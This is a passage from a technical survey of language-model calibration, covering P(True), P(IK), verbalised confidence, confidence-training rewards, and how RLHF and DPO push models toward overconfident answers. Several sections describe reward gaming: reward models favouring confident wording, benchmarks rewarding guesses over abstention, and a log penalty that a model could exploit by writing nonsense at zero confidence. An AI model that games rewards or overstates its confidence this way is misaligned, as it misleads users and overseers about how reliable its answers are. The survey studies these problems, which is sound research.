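where s is the factor for every answer with the top meaning (here 0.5) and g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will have that meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make these changes if g were available at every step.

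Their main condition is that a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. It does not need to predict which meaning is correct. A model can plausibly make this prediction when asked for the capital of France, but much less plausibly for a problem that takes a page of working, because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet taken.

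In this argument, the equivalence between calibration and the absence of a helpful reweighting is a theorem, but Nakkiran and colleagues assume, following Błasiok and colleagues, that pretraining removes every reweighting the model could easily learn.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly on grade-school mathematics problems. For each of five base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's own final answers, without using the correct answers. Models whose answers the add-on predicted well also tended to be well calibrated. The add-ons predicted worst when the models reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

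### The evidence from base models

The main experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Questions |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Mostly competition-level mathematics |
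| TriviaQA | Trivia |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |

Every prompt contained five solved examples, which set the style of the reply. Base models that answered directly, with a short phrase or one sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case on all four datasets. Calibration was about as good for full sentences as for short phrases, even though the examples had varied sentence structures to encourage different wordings. This supports the theory, because the wording of a full sentence is much harder to predict than its meaning.

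Model size made little difference to calibration. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated across the base models. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options, so the two kinds of calibration may develop differently.

The good results did not extend to all uses. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and in one comparison DPO harmed calibration more than SFT did. Base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on mathematics.

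### When every sample is wrong

Samples show how consistently a model answers. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic confidence is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it gave the right answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the method does not help when a model has learned an error from its training data and repeats it.

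Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested how well several scores separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question sets.

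| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, since no right answer can have a lower entropy than an error on which all the samples agree. The drop in the other two scores is more informative, because it suggests that the model's probabilities contain little sign of these errors in any form. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that sampling misses.

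Popular misconceptions probably account for only some of these errors. A misconception common on the web should mislead most models, yet Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained a detector on the internal signals of both models, which caught more of the self-consistent errors. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the answers themselves, using reinforcement learning that rewards each sampled answer for both correctness and agreement with the other samples.

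Wrong answers also agree more often than chance would suggest when the samples are not unanimous. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sampled eight answers per question from two post-trained Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, two answers chosen at random from the nine wrong options would match about 11% of the time. The models' wrong answers matched about 60% of the time with reasoning off, and more often with it on. The paper also cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Part of that agreement came from a preference for certain option positions.

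### Why quiz questions come out well

In the theorem, calibration over meanings is calibration against the meaning of the text that usually follows a question. For quiz questions, as for exam questions, that text is nearly always the correct answer, so base models can still be calibrated against the truth on trivia. The five solved examples in the prompt also show what kind of text should follow.

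Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception. Suppose again that 70% of the passages on a question repeat a misconception, in three wordings with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A perfect predictor would give its most likely string a probability of 0.4. Adding up the wordings raises the confidence in the false claim to 0.7. Although the sum better reflects how often people make the claim, it is a worse estimate of whether the claim is true.

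A few such questions would barely change a model's measured calibration on a trivia dataset. If 20 questions in 1,000 concerned misconceptions that the model repeated with a confidence of 0.95, they would add at most 0.019 to the ECE.

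## The case for asking the model whether its answer is true

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings makes a popular misconception look more certain, because the total still measures how often the model makes the claim. A more direct approach is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The probability that the next token is "yes" is then, at least in form, the probability that the answer is right.

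### P(True)

The best-known version is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 with a prompt of this form:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Canberra
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

They took the probability of "(A)" as the model's confidence in the answer. Other researchers use the words "True" and "False" themselves. Either way, some of the probability goes to other tokens, so Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, rescale the two verdicts to add up to 1:

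confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.54 and "False" has 0.06, the confidence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. The score ignores the other 0.40, though a remainder that large suggests the model might not have given a plain verdict.

Kadavath and colleagues first asked models to judge proposed answers from existing tests, half of them right and half wrong. Their 52-billion-parameter base model was well calibrated on these, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder, and without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 solved examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models. A likely reason is that a model's own wrong answers are ones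 it already rates as plausible.

Results improved again when the prompt included five of the model's own sampled answers. In one example, the model has to judge whether "James Monroe" is the right answer to a question about the third president of the United States, given samples that name Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The samples helped a good deal on trivia, arithmetic and story completion, but less on computer programs and worked mathematics solutions. Some of the gain may come from showing the model which answers recur, which is the same information semantic entropy uses.

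The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question and checked whether each was right. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict the label using cross-entropy loss. This loss is lowest when the prediction equals the fraction of answers that were right, which for this question is 20 out of 30, or about 0.67.

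The table compares a model trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks. Neither model was trained on the school mathematics problems in the last row. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model answers correctly more than half the time from the rest.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
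|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The model's training on trivia carried over only partly to other tasks. Its P(IK) scores ranked arithmetic questions very well, but it gave nearly every story-completion question a low P(IK), so its Brier score there was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 0.5 to every question.

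P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The evidence that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows is weaker. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only the second model got right. The second model's P(IK) was similarly higher on the questions that only it got right. Differences this small suggest that P(IK) mostly measures how hard a question is for models in general.

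### Asking for a number

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "likely". This verbalised confidence doesn't need access to logprobs, so it works with any chat model.

The best-known evidence for asking the model is *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested five chat models, all since replaced, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. It compared the models' stated confidence with what it calls their conditional probabilities, and reports that using stated confidence often cut the ECE by about half. The table gives the ECEs for two of the models.

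| Model | Questions | Conditional probability | Stated, with one guess | Stated, with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |

Much of the improvement came from asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, and using the most probable one. On SciQ, this cut the ECE by more than half for four of the five models, while a single guess helped much less. Tian and colleagues compare this to findings in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not improve calibration.

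Tian and colleagues did not use logprobs in their main comparison because most of the models did not provide them. Instead, the conditional probabilities in the table are semantic confidences estimated from ten samples. People still often cite the study as showing that stated confidence is better than logprobs.

The TruthfulQA results are the most relevant to the argument about truth, because agreement between samples cannot reveal a misconception that the model always repeats. Tian and colleagues measured how well each confidence measure ranks answers by accepting them one at a time, most confident first, and averaging the accuracy along the way. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.46 for agreement between samples, while on TriviaQA the two were nearly equal. GPT-4 also expressed much less confidence on TruthfulQA than on the other tests. It may have recognised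 the questions as tricky, and it may also have seen some of them in training, because they had been public since 2021.

### What newer models state

Many recent models state high confidence in nearly everything. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers to each mathematics problem in a large training set from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most of the wrong answers had high stated confidence too.

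Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. The AUROC was 0.56 for stated confidence, 0.60 for P(True), and 0.83 for the share of samples that agreed with an answer. The model also rated contradictory answers as likely to be true. Its confidences in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1, but the totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True). Rating each of six rival answers as nearly certain would produce a gap of about 5.

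*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) also found that token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence, as they had on medical exam questions. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered two multiple-choice tests without reasoning. Answer-letter probabilities had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numerical confidence. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 more than 98% of the time.

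Kumaran then showed each model its earlier answer and had it choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Numerical confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. For the letter probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how likely the model is to stand by an answer. Stated confidence is therefore useful for predicting what the model will do next, but it is a poor substitute for evidence that the answer is right.

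A smaller study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite ranking when it tested two model families on 100 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUROC by at least 0.11. Rewording the request for a confidence in the same answers changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If a user accepted only answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 or above, the new wording would reverse 4% to 9% of the decisions.

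The questions may explain the difference. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a model's wrong answers to such questions tend to vary between samples, which makes them easy to detect by sampling. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, however, every sample agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors.

### Training for the stated figure

Ordinary post-training rarely gives a model a reason to state accurate figures, but developers can supply one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q, and trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

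reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer, so the expected reward is highest when q equals the chance p that the answer is right. At that point, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

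A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. With q equal to p, the expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for an answer certain to be wrong. The model could therefore get a higher reward by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. The third row uses the average probability that the ordinarily trained model assigns to the answer's tokens.

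| Confidence score | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other tests | AUROC on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stated, reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Token probability, ordinary reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Training made the stated confidence far better calibrated than the token probabilities, with little loss of accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The stated confidence ranked answers better than the token probabilities did on the other tests, but not on HotpotQA. Its expected calibration error of 0.21 on those other tests is still too high to take the confidence figures at face value.

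Reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence figures that the model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a figure shrinks in proportion to the probability of writing it, so a model that almost never writes "0.3" learns very little about when 0.3 would be right. They therefore add a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value, and the model does not learn to imitate the reasoning in wrong answers.

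For Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the extra stage lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, the training subject, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. It raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions.

The probabilities of the confidence tokens offer another way around the problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability uᵢ that the model gives to each figure i from 0 to 100, and minimise

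loss = Σᵢ uᵢ (c − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.8 and "10" with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65, and moving probability from "90" to "10" reduces it, whichever figure the model would have written. After training on HotpotQA, the average ECE over five tests fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

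Training can also make a model's errors less dangerous by lowering its confidence in them. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a model was often confidently wrong before training of this kind, but that most of its errors afterward came with low confidence.

### "True" is a token too

The main objection is that the model's verdict is also predicted text. P(True) is the probability that the next token is "True", and pretraining sets it the same way it sets the probability of "Canberra". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies this argument to stated confidence, claiming that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. If 70% of writers believe a misconception, a good predictor of their text should assign a probability of about 70% to a writer calling it true. Kadavath and colleagues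 acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish between the truth and what humans say.

Supporters can reply that P(True) at least avoids most of the effects of wording, which the likelihood contrast of Srey and colleagues has to subtract. The proposed answer is part of the prompt, so rare words and length do not automatically lower its score, and it does not share probability with other phrasings. Length can still matter if a long, detailed answer looks more convincing.

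The stronger reply is that a model can be trained on whether its answers are correct. Each verdict is about a specific answer, so a developer can check that answer against the facts and use the result as a training label. The model then resembles the image classifiers for which reading a probability as confidence originally made sense, since its outputs are "right" and "wrong" and its training data record which one applies. P(IK) and the methods for training stated confidence work this way. Without such training, the objection largely stands, because only the text the model was trained on connects "True" with the facts.

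### The same answer from someone else

A model's verdict on an answer should not depend on who gave the answer if it measures only whether the answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether it does depend on this, using six post-trained open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They presented each of the four options for MMLU questions either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence in that option using P(True), a percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

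| Measure of confidence | Average rise when the answer is the model's own | Rise for GPT-5.2 | Average rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points | 0.261 |

The first and last columns of figures are averages over the six open models. The models' extra confidence in their own answers applied to both right and wrong options. Confidence across the four options should total 100%, but it totaled between 135% and 243% for answers from the user and between 198% and 315% for the model's own. The gap also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

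Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues assigned the options instead of letting the models choose them, so better answers cannot explain why the models were more confident in answers presented as their own. However, the two prompts differed slightly. The percentage prompt, for example, asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the effect. Either way, the result suggests that simply presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a verdict could improve the verdict. The result also fits Kumaran's account of stated confidence as a readiness to stand by an answer.

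### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Training against facts is the best answer to the objection, so it matters what a model learns from it. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories not used in training. Stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04 before training, while a score read from inside the network correlated with it at 0.73 after training.

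Yax and colleagues then checked whether this score followed accuracy or something else. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the right option, and consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. The two usually rise together, but they separate when a model is confidently wrong. If it puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

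On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, even though the model's accuracy was near 0 on many questions. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which is similar to the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training set, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with the other medical specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested the models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency again. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more the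 further a question was from the training data.

The models learned to predict their consistency early in training and their accuracy later, which supports the same conclusion. On science and medicine, they eventually predicted their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but their confidence on new topics still tracked their consistency. They had apparently learned which kinds of questions they get wrong, without gaining a general ability to detect false beliefs.

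On questions unlike those it was trained on, a trained confidence score gives roughly the same information as repeated sampling, with less computation, and it also misses the errors that a model repeats confidently. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the model alone, because a model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. Their models predicted accuracy without reasoning and before an answer was produced, so a model that evaluates a specific answer might do better. In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) was at least better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. Adding known misconceptions to the training questions would probably help with those misconceptions and closely related ones, but not with misconceptions that weren't included.

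## How training on human feedback changes the probabilities

The arguments that base models are calibrated all depend on the pretraining loss, which penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead optimises a score for whole answers. This favours always giving the best-rated answer, however uncertain it is.

### What a reward does to a probability

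RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model:

Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ p(y | x) ln[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here p₀ is the starting model, p is the new one, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and both sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

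The best possible p has a simple formula:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, replace p₀ in the objective with p* × Z × exp(−r / β). The rewards cancel, which leaves β ln Z(x) minus β times the divergence between p and p*. Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when p equals p*.

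RLHF therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r / β) and rescales the results. The log-odds between any two answers change by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the first answer's probability after training.

| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
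| 1 in favour of the first answer | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.996 |
| None | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 in favour of the second answer | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.010 |

With β = 0.2, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e⁵, or about 148. Its probability rises to 0.99 or higher whether it started at 0.6 or 0.4, which removes most of the original uncertainty.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the same operation, called exponential tilting, for the reweightings in their theorem about calibration over meanings. The cross-entropy loss determines how far to tilt in their theorem, whereas the reward does in RLHF.

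The new probability depends on both how often an answer follows the question in text and how high a reward it gets. It equals the answer's chance of being right only if the reward corrects the starting probability by exactly the right amount. Suppose the starting model gives a popular answer a probability of 0.7 and a rival answer 0.3, but the rival is 90% likely to be right given the evidence. With β = 0.2, a reward gap of 0.61 in the rival's favor would raise its probability to 0.9, while a gap of 1 would raise it to 0.985. Raters can't aim for a gap of 0.61 because it depends on β and the starting probabilities, which they don't see.

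Rewarding only correct answers can still make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 on a large group of questions, and nothing in the questions shows which answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the first answer earns an average of 0.6 because it is right 60% of the time, and the second earns 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With β = 0.2, training raises the first answer's probability to 0.80, although it is still right only 60% of the time. The accuracy of sampled answers rises from 52% to 56%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy sees an improvement.

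These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The formula still shows which way the probabilities move and that they move further when β is lower.

### Why DPO keeps widening the margin

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r = β ln(p / p₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer, so the change in an answer's logprob can stand in for its reward. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

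−ln σ(βΔ), with Δ = ln[p(y₁) / p₀(y₁)] − ln[p(y₂) / p₀(y₂)]

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The margin Δ measures how far training has moved the odds in favour of the preferred answer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Its slope, −βσ(−βΔ), is always negative, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less. Raising βΔ from 3 to 5, for example, lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.007.

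This applies when the same answer wins every time the pair appears, which is always true if the dataset records only one verdict per pair. If the data recorded many votes and 70% favoured y₁, the loss would be lowest at βΔ = 0.85. At β = 0.1, that would still multiply the odds of y₁ over the other answer by about 4,800, so a 70% majority among raters can become near certainty in the model.

A wide margin between two answers does not make either of them certain. The loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Huang and colleagues assume that the growing margin appears as a gap between the two most likely first tokens, but this needs to be checked by measurement.

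### Rewards for sounding sure

Reward models also respond to stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer. They then compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

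Models trained with such rewards state high confidence. On a set of common-sense questions, two models with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a range of confidence scores, while the versions with further preference training gave mostly high scores.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high stated confidence on the better answer of a pair and low stated confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

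reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score for the answer without its stated confidence, the average covers recent answers, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 with 0.1. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 and 1.8, so high confidence now costs it reward. Both remedies lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence compared with ordinary RLHF, with similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics, the first lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points. Neither remedy needs answers marked right or wrong, but both therefore rely on the reward model to recognise a good answer, and what it rates highly may still be false.

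These experiments measured stated confidence, but raters' preference for confident wording should affect logprobs too. If raters score "It's Canberra" above "I think it's Canberra", RLHF raises the logprob of the plain wording and lowers that of the hedged one, even though the model has learned nothing new about Australia's capital.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers also choose training methods by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. They reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

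Suppose training uses the same grading, and the model initially says "I don't know" half of the time and otherwise gives an answer that is right 40% of the time. The answer gets an average reward of 0.4, and "I don't know" gets 0. According to the reward formula with β = 0.2, training raises the probability of answering from 0.5 to 0.88, but the answer is still right only 40% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer would score 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right would gain 0.5 points on average, and one with an 80% chance would lose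 1. This scoring rewards a model for answering only when its chance of being right is above the target, but a model could learn to do that without its logprobs becoming calibrated.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters A to D on multiple-choice questions against how often those letters were right. The base model was well calibrated, but the model was much less so after reinforcement learning.

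Forgetting probably wasn't the cause, because the average score on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam benchmark barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% after RLHF. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. The chemistry olympiad score rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, for example, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and the GPT-4 charts cover only single-letter answers. They also compare the model only before and after all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning and how much from the fine-tuning before it.

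### Five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions, 9,758 from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. They used the length-normalised probability of each model's most likely answer as the measure of confidence. They concentrated on wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above, because a user who checks only low-confidence answers would miss them. For example, one post-trained model named Saskatoon, rather than Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987.

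In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the base model and the second for the post-trained one.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | Share of answers at 0.95 or above that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3%, 41.6% | 97, 1,366 | 96%, 75% | 0.097, 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9%, 37.9% | 50, 1,768 | 97%, 74% | 0.042, 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3%, 45.6% | 38, 596 | 97%, 89% | 0.018, 0.262 |
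| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7%, 47.6% | 56, 560 | 97%, 89% | 0.017, 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0%, 43.4% | 104, 2,061 | 96%, 77% | 0.066, 0.371 |

Post-training increased the number of these confident errors by a factor of 10 to 35. The factors are so large partly because the base models made very few such errors. The share of confident answers that were right is a steadier measure and more useful to users. When a base model's confidence was 0.95 or above, its answer was right about 96% of the time, which roughly matched its confidence. At the same confidence level, the post-trained versions were right between 74% and 89% of the time.

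Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so grading mistakes do not explain the result. When Huang and colleagues sampled again, about two-thirds of the errors came back unchanged, which suggests that most were not accidents of a single run.

### Could lower accuracy or longer answers explain it?

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair, which raised the total number of wrong answers by only 14% to 24%, far too little to explain a tenfold increase in confident wrong answers. The fall in accuracy could explain more of the increase in ECE. If confidence had not changed, a ten-point fall could have added about 0.10 to the ECE, roughly 40% of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo.

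Huang and colleagues' breakdown by dataset contradicts their main results on accuracy. In the breakdown, Mistral 7B's accuracy rises after post-training, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, but its confident errors still increase 26-fold. Qwen3 8B's confident errors increase 35-fold in the main results but only 10-fold in the breakdown. The two sets of figures can't describe the same test, so the exact multipliers are unreliable. Both sets still show confident errors increasing, whether accuracy falls or rises.

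Answer length is a more serious problem, because a length-normalised probability can rise when an answer gets longer. Suppose the first token of a name has a probability of 0.6 and every later token is nearly certain. The score is 0.84 for a three-token answer and 0.96 for a twelve-token answer. The longer answer passes the threshold, although the probability of the name's first token is still 0.6. Chat models tend to write longer answers, so length could produce confident errors without any change in what the model has learned.

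The best test comes from Tülu 3, a series built on Llama 3.1 8B with a model released after each stage of post-training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses automatic checks instead of human preferences. Answers stayed short throughout the series.

| Stage | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | Share of answers at 0.95 or above that were right | First-token entropy (nats) | Average tokens in a wrong answer |
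|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96% | 3.63 | 2.6 |
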